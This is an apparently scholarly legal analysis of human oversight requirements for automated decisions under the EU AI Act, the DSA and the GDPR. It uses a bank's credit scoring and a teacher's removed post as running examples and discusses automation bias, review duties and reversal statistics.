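Paragraph 5 adds that a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Such systems recognise people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that a traveller matches her own passport. If a stadium camera matches a visitor with a banned hooligan, the club cannot turn him away based on the match alone.

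How much the second confirmation adds depends on how "separately" is read. An official who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree. A purposive reader would therefore want each official to compare the images without knowing the other's answer. Recital 73 is less strict. It allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and accepts that it could be sufficient for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. This concerns only how the verifications are recorded, and the officials still have to carry them out, although a formalist could conclude that two log entries are enough.

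The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception can remove the check where a mistake does the most harm. A government might argue that a border guard on a night shift cannot always wait for a second colleague. The exception needs a basis in law, so a police force cannot excuse itself, and the rest of Article 14 continues to apply.

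### A duty to be aware

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The drafting history offers little explanation for the reference, which was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The European Parliament had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment, and mentioned experiments, but the final recitals omit this warning.

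Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act puts this duty mainly on the wrong party. Researchers attribute automation bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, training, screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the other causes. Yet Article 14(4)(b) addresses only the provider, and its aim is awareness, although some of the best remedies, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

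Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the provision on automation bias as a duty to notify, and meet it with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that this is not enough because Article 14 demands effective oversight, so a provider has to check whether its measures raise awareness and should adopt measures that make the bias less likely. The literal counterargument is that legislators wrote "remain aware" when they could have written "avoid". Laux and Ruschemeier concede that the cautious wording may reflect researchers' uncertainty about the causes of the bias and its remedies in high-risk uses of AI.

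Laux and Ruschemeier's own reading would be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. One bad decision seldom proves that an overseer relied too much on the system, since the overseer may have weighed the file carefully and still been wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. Providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach.

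The Act does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust software that is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines, and that providers therefore have an incentive to encourage too many overrides. The aim in paragraph 2 counts against that preference, because an analyst can harm an applicant's rights as much by wrongly rejecting a favourable score as by wrongly accepting an unfavourable one. A purposive reader therefore has no reason to welcome overrides for their own sake.

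### What the bank has to add

Article 26(2) requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal was less detailed on this point. Article 26 also obliges the bank to follow the provider's instructions for use, but leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources.

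The Act does not define "support", the least familiar of the four conditions. It could include enough time for each file, a technician to call when the scores look odd, and a manager who backs an analyst's decision to override the system. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal for overriding the software, but Article 26 does not. Even so, a bank that punished analysts for disagreeing with the software would have trouble showing that they had authority or support.

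Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 and conclude that deployers, too, must make overseers aware of automation bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible but not certain. Without it, there can be cases where neither the vendor nor the deployer is clearly responsible. Suppose a vendor supplies an excellent screen and a bank assigns four hundred files a day. If the vendor recommended forty, the bank has ignored the instructions and is clearly at fault. If the vendor recommended nothing, it can blame the bank's workload and the bank can blame the vendor's manual.

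All providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, now requires them only to take measures to support its development. The recitals cite the burden on smaller companies. People who oversee high-risk systems still need the "necessary" training under Article 26(2), so the bank cannot rely on the weaker duty for its analysts.

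### A manual, a stop button and a certificate

Suppose the vendor supplies an override field, a stop button and a two-hundred-page manual with a paragraph on automation bias. The bank appoints three analysts, gives them authority in their job descriptions and puts them through a one-hour online course that ends with a certificate. Nobody has checked whether they understood the course or planted a wrong score to see if they would notice.

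On a formalistic reading, both companies have complied, and perhaps no outsider will look more closely before the system goes on sale. For credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own compliance without an independent body. The provider's technical documentation must assess the oversight measures needed, but the provider can write this assessment without observing any analysts at work. Before first using the system, the bank must describe its oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, but that article does not require it to test them. Market surveillance authorities can investigate later.

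This reading has a respectable basis, because the AI Act borrows much of its structure from product safety law, which Laux and Ruschemeier describe as a formalised evaluation against a baseline of acceptable risk. On this view, the vendor has done enough by supplying the button, just as a carmaker has to fit brakes but is not responsible for a driver who fails to use them.

But carmakers also test whether ordinary drivers can stop the car. A vendor that has never seen an analyst use its screen has little basis for claiming that people can effectively oversee the system. Similarly, Article 26(2) requires the bank to choose overseers with the "necessary" competence, which depends on the task, and a certificate from a one-hour course is only weak evidence that an analyst can recognise a misleading score. A purposive reader would ask for some evidence that the arrangement works, without insisting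 that overseers catch every error. The Act does not specify what this evidence must be, so the vendor still faces the uncertainty that formalists complain about.

### Systems that escape through "proper human review"

All of these duties depend on the system being high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that appear in Annex III if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions. It lists four conditions, any one of which is enough:

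- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider judges for itself whether a condition applies. It must document its assessment, register the system and show the documentation to an authority on request. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so it does not cover the bank's credit scoring.

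The two readings conflict directly on the third condition. Suppose an official in a benefits office grants a family housing support. Software then issues an alert that the office has refused most similar claims. A second official sees the alert and changes the decision to a refusal. On a formalistic reading, a person reviewed the alert, so the software did not influence the outcome "without proper human review", and the provider can treat the software as exempt. On a purposive reading, proper review requires the second official to return to the evidence that persuaded the first, because the family may have special circumstances that the similar claims lacked.

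A nominal reviewer deprives the applicant of the safeguards for automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, such a reviewer can take the whole system out of the high-risk rules, including the duty to design it for effective oversight. The reviewer then has no right under Article 14 to a screen that explains the system's alerts or to a warning about automation bias, even though the exemption depends on sound review.

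The Commission supports the purposive reading in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, published more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5). It defines "proper" review as "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer must consider both the elements of the original assessment and the system's result, and the system should give information about a discrepancy, not only flag it. The system may compare a finished decision with earlier ones, but it may not derive criteria from them and propose a new assessment. The Commission wants all four conditions for the exemption read narrowly because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says that a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

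The draft applies the same approach to the other conditions. Sorting visa documents into fixed folders is a narrow procedural task, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is not. A tool that finds the relevant legal provisions for an official may be preparatory, unless it also recommends an outcome in the case. Providers also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft exempts only components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

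Laux and Ruschemeier, writing before the draft appeared, criticised the exemption for setting no standard for the person who makes the decision. They noted that people can rely too much on a system even when it is meant only to support them. The definition of "proper" review answers part of this criticism. A problem remains because the provider assesses the system before selling it, while the review takes place later, in an office the provider does not control. A provider could write "users must review every alert thoroughly" in the manual and rely on that sentence. The Commission is sceptical of such statements in a related context. It would still treat a system as high-risk if the provider's terms exclude high-risk uses but its advertising promotes them.

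Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) observes that the Commission appears to recognise no general exemption for systems without significant risk, so a harmless tool that meets none of the four conditions would remain high-risk. Its provider could make its own purposive argument that the exemption exists to free harmless systems, and could add that the article does not expressly limit the exemption to systems that meet one of the conditions. The Commission answers that the list is exhaustive. That is probably right, because Article 6(6) gives the Commission a power to add conditions for low-risk systems, which it would hardly need if providers could add their own. The Commission's guidelines are a draft and not binding, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

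### Part of the decision, or outside it

"Oversight" suggests watching a process from outside rather than taking part in it. Baum and Laux (2026) develop this distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person's role constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and corrective if the process runs by default but she can stop it or change the result.

At one bank, the software cannot send a refusal until an employee clicks "confirm". The employee acts as a gate, even if she gives the refusal little thought. At another bank, refusals go out after ten minutes unless an employee vetoes them, so she acts as a switch. When the employee is at lunch, refusals wait at the first bank but still go out at the second.

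Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for the gate, a narrower use than is common, and call the switch a "human on the loop". They think Article 22 of the GDPR is naturally read as requiring a gate and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch. A person acting as a switch provides oversight in their sense only if that person is also systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. An employee who approves every refusal without judgment is therefore part of the decision but does not oversee the system. One who vetoes a few refusals after real scrutiny may protect applicants better.

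They also distinguish correction by its timing. A person can intervene while the system runs, review its decisions afterwards, or set limits beforehand. Only intervention while the system runs can change a particular decision before it reaches the applicant. An auditor who finds in next month's logs that the software confuses people with the same name can help later applicants, but by then the software's error has already led to an applicant's refusal.

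The distinction explains well why a mandatory click may achieve nothing, but it describes the two laws less exactly. Data protection authorities and courts already ask whether the person had a real influence on the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR requires more than a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act is not purely corrective, because two of its provisions are gates. Its paragraph on automation bias refers in particular to systems that make recommendations for decisions that people take, and its rule on biometric matches forbids any action until two people have confirmed the match. Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's own terms, so these points limit the use of their scheme in court more than they refute it.

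One person can hold both roles. At a small bank, the analyst who decides on loans may also be the only person able to notice that the software has gone wrong. She would be supervising a process she is part of, and Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest and automation bias. They suggest having someone else examine patterns across many decisions and having the system show the analyst where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark. Even a separate overseer can lose her independence. Baum and Laux give the example of a hospital doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that she perceives danger in much the same way the system detects it, even when she overrides the system.

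### Why compliance with Article 14 does not settle Article 22

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank with good human oversight under the AI Act has not thereby dealt with the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves unaffected (Article 2(7)). Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act concern how the provider designs a system and how the deployer staffs it, while Article 22 GDPR concerns how a decision about one person was made. After SCHUFA, they argue, a score can be an automated decision if the final decision rests decisively on it, even if the responsible employee has real power to decide otherwise.

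The second bank in the veto example shows that they are right about the basic point. Its overseer could be well trained and have every ability listed in Article 14, yet on an ordinary day most refusals would go out without her looking at them. Those refusals would be solely automated, so the bank would still need one of the GDPR's grounds for automating them.

Their reading of SCHUFA is more open to dispute. The Court did not examine what the lender's employees could do, so it did not decide how much their powers matter. A bank could argue that analysts who question the score, and sometimes lend despite it, do not draw strongly on it. The EU's data protection authorities were more optimistic about human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier report that, in a 2021 opinion on the proposed AI Act, the authorities stated that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject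 to solely automated decisions. That opinion predates both SCHUFA and the final text of the Act.

The two positions are compatible if "could" is read literally. Records of analysts examining individual files and changing some results would help the bank under both laws. A certificate that the system complies with Article 14 would not help the bank much under the GDPR, because it contains nothing about the refused applicant.

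### An explanation even when a person decided

If the bank bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 of the AI Act gives the applicant herself the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity.

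Unlike the GDPR's special right to information, Article 86 requires only that the decision be based on the system's output, so the bank cannot avoid it by having an employee approve that output. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Refusals by software alone will therefore mostly fall under the GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet*, while Article 86 helps people when both software and a person were involved in the decision.

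It could also help close the gap that Lazcoz and de Hert found in the GDPR, by letting people find out what that person did. A truthful account of the system's role would have to show whether the bank's employee assessed the application or only passed on the result, and the applicant could use it to argue that Article 22 applied after all. A bank that reads the law formalistically might instead reply that the software "supported" a decision by its staff. Formalistic and purposive readings could differ on whether that reply is a meaningful explanation.

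Article 86 does not entitle her to a second assessment or require the bank to correct anything. It also does not apply to systems that are exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3), so the family in the benefits example could not use it if the provider correctly assessed its system as exempt.

### Missing standards and later dates

Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could make "effectively" more precise. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI. The others,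 including those on human oversight, were still in development.

Providers therefore have no harmonised standard on how long an overseer needs for a file or whether they must test their screens with real users. The eventual standard could strengthen either reading. If it requires only features and documents, a vendor could gain a presumption of compliance by supplying a manual and a stop button, whereas a presumption based on trials in which people have to find errors would be considerably better evidence that oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. They consider empirical testing a possible "gold standard" but expect little support for requiring it for every high-risk system. Even a demanding standard would create a presumption only for the system's design, and the bank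 would still have to show under Article 26 that its analysts had the necessary competence and support.

The European Commission has announced separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, already offers a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. Neither kind of guidance creates a presumption of compliance.

The duties were postponed partly because the standards were delayed. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I, instead of August 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes credit scoring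 high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A credit applicant will probably be unable to rely on Article 86 before then.

Some systems may remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. The Commission's May draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but it predates the final amendments. A bank that keeps its old scoring software unchanged could therefore still use it in 2028 without having to meet Article 26, while a competitor that buys a new system would need trained overseers from the first day.

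## DSA: human review of content moderation complaints

The AI Act does not list content moderation as a high-risk use, so a platform's filters are not subject to the oversight duties that will apply to a bank's credit scoring. A user who wants a person to review a removed post has to rely on the DSA and, in more serious cases, also on the GDPR.

Suppose a history teacher posts a photograph of a 1930s fascist poster on a large social network, with a caption explaining how the propaganda worked. Within seconds, software recognises the symbol on the poster and removes the post under the platform's rule against extremist material, without anyone at the platform reading the caption.

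### From the filter to the dispute body

Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to send the teacher a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the removal, the rule she broke and the ways to challenge the decision. The platform must also tell her whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision. It can generate and send the statement automatically.

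She then complains to the platform under Article 20. If the platform rejects her complaint, Article 21 lets her choose an out-of-court body certified by a national regulator and take the dispute there for free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in a highly complex dispute. Its decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the procedure in good faith. She can also go to court at any stage.

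| Step | What the DSA requires | Is a person required? |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects and removes the post | Diligent, objective and proportionate enforcement (Article 14) | No |
| Another user reports a post as illegal | A timely, diligent and objective decision, with disclosure of any automation (Article 16) | No |
| Statement of reasons | Facts, grounds, use of automation and routes of appeal (Article 17) | No |
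| Internal complaint | A reasoned decision under the supervision of qualified staff (Article 20) | Yes, but in a disputed role |
| Out-of-court dispute | A decision by an independent, expert body (Article 21) | Probably, since the article refers to the body's "members" |
| Court | A judgment under national law | Yes |

The law therefore requires a human reviewer only after the teacher has complained, which may be weeks after the anniversary for which she wrote the post. In their Verfassungsblog post, Schwemer and Koivisto doubt whether a review at this stage can repair the harm that an automated removal has already done. Delay makes this worse, and a parliamentary question, the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites a report that proceedings often went more than 90 or 180 days without a decision.

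News organisations have somewhat better protection under the European Media Freedom Act. A very large platform must generally give a recognised media service its reasons and 24 hours to reply before suspending the service or restricting its content for breaking the platform's terms. It must also prioritise the service's complaints. However, the law does not expressly require a person to read the reply.

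### Why software may decide first

Article 20(6) applies only to decisions on complaints. If the legislators had wanted a person to take part in the original removal, they could have put the same requirement in Article 14 or 17. They instead defined content moderation as activities "whether automated or not" and required platforms to disclose when software makes the decision, which would be pointless if the law forbade automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) drew the same inference from Article 17 in draft guidelines published for consultation.

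The practical argument against having people review every moderation decision is the volume of content. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman report in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. Reviewing each removed comment for only ten seconds would take more than 3 million hours, or about 8,000 people working full time for the quarter. Moderators would also have to review the comments that YouTube kept.

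Speed also matters, because a recording of a shooting can reach millions of people before a moderator opens it, and a scam advertisement can empty several bank accounts over a weekend. In its *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025), Google argues that human review of every case is "neither possible nor desirable", given the volume of content and the round-the-clock activity. Google has an interest in saying so, but the volume of content supports its claim that reviewing every case is impossible. There is also some support for calling it undesirable, because automatic removal spares moderators from watching a good deal of violence and abuse.

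These arguments justify automatic removal, but it still makes mistakes. As the EDPB draft points out, even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. An error rate of 1% on YouTube's removed comments would mean 11.6 million wrongful removals in three months. According to the Commission's impact assessment for the DSA, platforms had fewer moderators at work during the Covid-19 pandemic and so relied more on automation, and wrongful removals and appeals both increased.

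Moderation errors also affect some users more than others. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites a statistic about Meta's software for detecting terrorist content, from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to press reports on the leak, the software wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. That figure is some years old and ambiguous. It could mean that 77% of deletions were wrong or, much less plausibly, that the software deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. On either reading, Arabic speakers needed a good complaints process more than the platform's average error rate would suggest.

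### Watching the queue or reading the post

Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and they may not be made by software alone. The platform might handle the teacher's complaint in one of two ways.

In the first, software compares the teacher's post with the rule again and rejects her complaint. A supervisor watches a dashboard that shows 50,000 such rejections a day. She can halt the software if the numbers look strange, and she checks 200 cases each afternoon, but the teacher's complaint is not among them. In the second, a reviewer opens the complaint, reads the caption, sees that the post criticises the propaganda and restores it.

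Griffin and Stallman defend something close to the first arrangement on textual grounds. "Supervision" can mean overseeing a process without handling every case. Recital 58 describes complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used", and they stress that the phrase refers to systems, not to individual complaints.

Their other argument is purposive, although it leads to fewer individual reviews. They oppose making a badly paid worker glance at every complaint, because a heavier workload is likely to produce more rubber-stamping. They would prefer a smaller, better trained staff who examine representative samples of decisions, understand what triggered the software and correct it. If reviewers find that the software confuses reports about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, correcting it could help thousands of users who never complained. They make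 an exception for people who lose their whole account, arguing that these users should generally be able to communicate with a person.

The wording seems to me the weaker part of their case, at least for a court that starts with the article rather than the recital.

Article 20(6) requires that "the decisions", meaning the reasoned decisions that the platform sends to complainants, be taken under "supervision" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". If a supervisor at a dashboard satisfied both conditions, the second would add nothing to the first. If designing the software or labelling its training data counted as human involvement, no moderation would be solely automated. The second condition would then never exclude anything, and the Court of Justice avoids readings that leave a provision without effect.

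The drafting history supports the same reading. The Commission's 2020 proposal prohibited platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. The legislators kept that prohibition and added supervision by qualified staff, so they evidently meant to strengthen the rule.

The DSA's goals partly support both individual review and sampling. Article 20(4) requires the platform to reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, and recital 58 says that users should be able to contest decisions easily and effectively. Checking a sample does not help the teacher if nobody reads her explanation. Separate rules in Articles 34 and 35 address system-wide faults by requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their moderation. Even so, if a reviewer restores one post without reporting the error, the software can still remove the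 next teacher's poster. Article 20(6) is probably best read as requiring a person to contribute to each complaint decision, while the Act's wider goals call for sampling as well.

How much the person must contribute is less certain. Software could summarise the complaint, find similar cases and suggest an answer, and a reviewer could settle an obvious duplicate in seconds. A literal reader would require a person even when the software recommends restoring a post, because the article covers every complaint decision. A purposive reader might see little point in making the teacher wait for someone to confirm that she was right. The case is harder if someone else reported the post, since that person also has an interest in the outcome.

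This reading is less impractical than Griffin and Stallman suggest. If a platform received 10 million complaints a year, reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 330,000 hours, the work of roughly 200 full-time employees. At ten minutes each, the platform would need about 1,000. Griffin and Stallman put the number of Facebook's moderators at 15,000 worldwide. This hypothetical calculation leaves out long videos and rare languages, but complaints are far fewer than removals, and Article 23 lets platforms suspend processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

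Human reviewers can disagree about a post even when they read it in context. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged for their part in a political crisis. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, whose software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement. One human reviewer found a violation and another did not. Meta's policy experts then decided that the video could stay, and its Oversight Board, a semi-independent appeals body, agreed after consulting specialists. The case shows why Article 20(6) requires "appropriately qualified" staff, since reviewers had to be able to tell whether the politician was threatening people or using a figure of speech.

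### Diligence, error rates and languages

Other duties in the DSA make a purely nominal review harder to defend. Article 14(4) requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Proportionality suggests that closing an account deserves more care than hiding a comment. Article 20(4) also requires diligence in handling complaints, so a reviewer who confirms rejections without reading them would put the platform in breach even if her presence satisfied Article 20(6).

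Under Article 15, platforms must also publish the number of complaints, the median time taken to decide them, the number of reversals, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break down these accuracy indicators and their moderation staff by official EU language, and to describe the staff's qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support.

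A formalist can correctly say that Article 42, taken alone, only requires disclosure, so a platform with one Maltese-speaking moderator complies by reporting that it has one. But it would be odd for legislators to require platforms to report linguistic expertise if any employee could supervise any complaint. A regulator could also use the figures as evidence under Article 20, for example by asking how one person can diligently handle several thousand complaints a week.

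If a platform counts a removal as an error only when a reviewer reverses it, careless reviewers can lower the published error rate and make the software look more accurate. Experts could produce a more reliable figure by examining a random sample of removals without knowing what the software or the first reviewer decided.

### Copyright filters and terrorist content

Two more specific laws place human review at different points in the process. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large content-sharing platforms liable for protected works that users upload without permission, unless the platforms have made their best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. Under Article 17(9), decisions to block or remove uploads must be "subject to human review", and the provision links this review to the user's complaint.

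The Copyright Directive's wording attaches human review to decisions, whereas recital 58 of the DSA attaches it to systems. Griffin and Stallman's supporters could argue that the DSA's legislators chose "supervision" because they wanted a looser requirement. But the Copyright Directive, unlike the DSA, does not expressly ban solely automated complaint decisions or specify the reviewer's qualifications, so neither text proves much about the other.

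The Terrorist Content Regulation of 2021 provides for human involvement before anyone complains. If a hosting service uses technical tools as part of its specific measures against terrorist content, Article 5(3) requires safeguards to ensure accuracy and protect lawful material, "in particular through human oversight and verification". It does not clearly require a person to verify every removal, and a service could argue that checking uncertain matches is enough. The regulation's one-hour deadline applies in a separate procedure, in which a national authority has already assessed the material and ordered its removal.

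The Court of Justice examined the copyright rules in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided on 26 April 2022. Poland argued that platforms could meet their duties only by filtering uploads automatically before publication, and that this violated freedom of expression. The Court accepted that large platforms had to use automatic filters and that filtering restricted this freedom. As Schwemer and Koivisto note in their Verfassungsblog post, the Court considered safeguards all the more necessary because the interference came from an automated process. It dismissed Poland's action because it found the safeguards in Article 17 sufficient.

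Human review of complaints was only one of those safeguards. Article 17(7) also obliges platforms not to block lawful uploads, such as parodies and quotations. The Court concluded that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also cannot be required to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to recognise it as unlawful. The complaint procedure supplements these limits by covering uploads that platforms still block by mistake.

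A platform therefore cannot excuse a crude copyright filter by having a complaints procedure. This reasoning applies only partly to the history teacher's case, because the state had effectively compelled platforms to use copyright filters, while her platform was enforcing its own rules. But Article 14(4) of the DSA requires the platform to consider her freedom of expression, so she could still cite the judgment against software that treats every picture of a fascist symbol as support for fascism.

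### What the reversal figures measure

The largest platforms now automate most of their removal decisions. TikTok said in August 2025 that automated tools found and removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules, and Meta also describes most of its moderation as automatic in its DSA reports.

Users often win when they complain. The Commission counted roughly 165 million moderation decisions that people in the EU contested through platforms' internal systems in about two years. Platforms reversed some 50 million of them, or around 30%. Dispute bodies reverse a larger share. The Commission reported that they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the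 platform's decision in more than three quarters of its first roughly 1,500 decisions.

These percentages do not measure the error rate of the original decisions, because complainants are not a random sample of users. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. Of the 20,000 users who complain, 8,000 are right, and reviewers restore 6,000 of their posts. The reversal rate is 30%, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. The complaints procedure has corrected only 12% of the mistakes, since most users whose posts were wrongly removed never complained. If hurried reviewers restore only 1,000 posts the following year, out of the same number of complaints, the reversal rate falls to 5%, and the platform can present the decline as an improvement in its software.

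The selection is stronger at a dispute body, which mainly hears from people who are persistent, well informed or very sure that they are right. Appeals Centre Europe's figure also includes default decisions for users in cases where the platform did not provide the disputed content, so it partly measures how well platforms cooperate. A high reversal rate still shows that many users had good reason to continue, but it does not show how many of the users who stopped should have continued.

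HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between April 2024 and July 2025. The test consisted of 301 reports of illegal content, 134 internal complaints and 50 proceedings before four dispute bodies. Qualified lawyers first checked that the material was highly likely to be illegal. A platform's refusal to act is therefore stronger evidence of a wrong decision than it would be in an ordinary sample, but the results provide little evidence about borderline posts or lawful posts that platforms remove.

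### Enforcement against complaint systems

Regulators have so far concentrated on whether users can complain properly. In June 2025 the Commission made commitments by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on its complaint system. On 24 October 2025 it announced preliminary findings against Meta that the appeal systems of Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their position or submit supporting evidence.

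That finding is relevant to the two readings because a reviewer who receives the teacher's photograph without her explanation can only repeat the software's assessment, however well qualified the reviewer is. The findings were preliminary, so Meta could contest them or offer changes. If the Commission confirms an infringement, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into X's complaint system in November 2025. It wanted to know whether users could appeal when X refused to remove content they had reported, and whether X told them about that right. The Commission fined X €120 million the following month over other DSA issues, such as X's paid verification badges.

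These cases do not settle what "supervision" means. The parliamentary question mentioned above asks the Commission how it enforces the ban on solely automated complaint decisions. Enforcement is difficult from outside the platform. A user who receives a standard rejection four seconds after complaining may suspect that nobody read her complaint, but a platform can easily add a delay. Investigators would need to see the reviewers' instructions, workloads and logs.

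### When Article 22 of the GDPR applies as well

A moderation decision can also be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if no person has a real influence on it and it significantly affects the user. The EDPB applied the first condition strictly in its draft guidelines of September 2025. It would still consider a removal solely automated if the human involvement was not meaningful, or if the moderator "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation.

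The second half of that test uses wording from SCHUFA, where it described a lender's reliance on another company's score. The draft applied it to moderators and software within the same platform. Read literally, the wording could cover a moderator who studies every post but has good reason to trust an accurate tool. The EDPB mentions no change to this test in its summary of later changes.

Whether the effect is significant is more contested. The draft said only that some removals could affect users significantly. Google replied that the vast majority would not, and contrasted them with decisions about voting rights, entry to a country or housing benefit. Google seems right about most single posts. It also described the loss of posting privileges as relatively minor, which is less convincing for someone who earns a living from a video channel. Closing her account would also have a legal effect,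 because it would end her contract with the platform.

The consultation drew 33 contributions, more than half of them from companies and business associations (EDPB, 2026). Several respondents shared Google's concern and objected to applying Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content. The EDPB adopted version 2.0 of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026.

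The final version leaves moderation within Article 22 but makes automated moderation easier to justify. Its section on reports of illegal content recognises moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and accepts that the DSA provides suitable safeguards under Article 22(2)(b), the exception for decisions authorised by law. Google had asked for almost exactly this. Recognising a substantial public interest also matters for sensitive data, such as political opinions, because Article 22(4) otherwise permits automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent. Elsewhere the guidelines go further than Google wanted, leaving open whether a recommender system's choice of what to show someone could itself be a "decision" if the consequences are serious.

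In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated human intervention as one of the minimum safeguards for automated decisions authorised by law. Suppose the platform automatically closes the teacher's account after a third removal for illegal content and relies on the DSA as its authorisation. If Article 20(6) allowed software to reject her complaint while a supervisor monitored the totals, the DSA would not guarantee her that intervention. She could then argue either that the exception for decisions authorised by law does not cover the platform or that Article 20(6) must be read as requiring a human reviewer to examine her case. Griffin and Stallman would also want a person to hear her, because she has lost her whole account. If the platform had removed only one photograph, Article 22 GDPR would probably not apply, and she could rely only on the wording of Article 20(6).

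## Whether reviewers catch errors, and how to test it

Even if the law entitles the history teacher to have a person examine her complaint, that person may repeat the software's mistake, and a bank analyst who reads every loan file may do the same. How often reviewers notice errors is an empirical question that researchers studied in aviation long before the GDPR. More recent experiments involve the kinds of decision EU law covers, such as lending, hiring and public services.

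### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a bank's software grants or refuses loans and gets a share e of its decisions wrong. An analyst with detection rate d and false override rate f then reviews every decision. Because there are only two possible answers, changing a wrong one makes it right and changing a right one makes it wrong. The error rate after her review is therefore:

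e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds.

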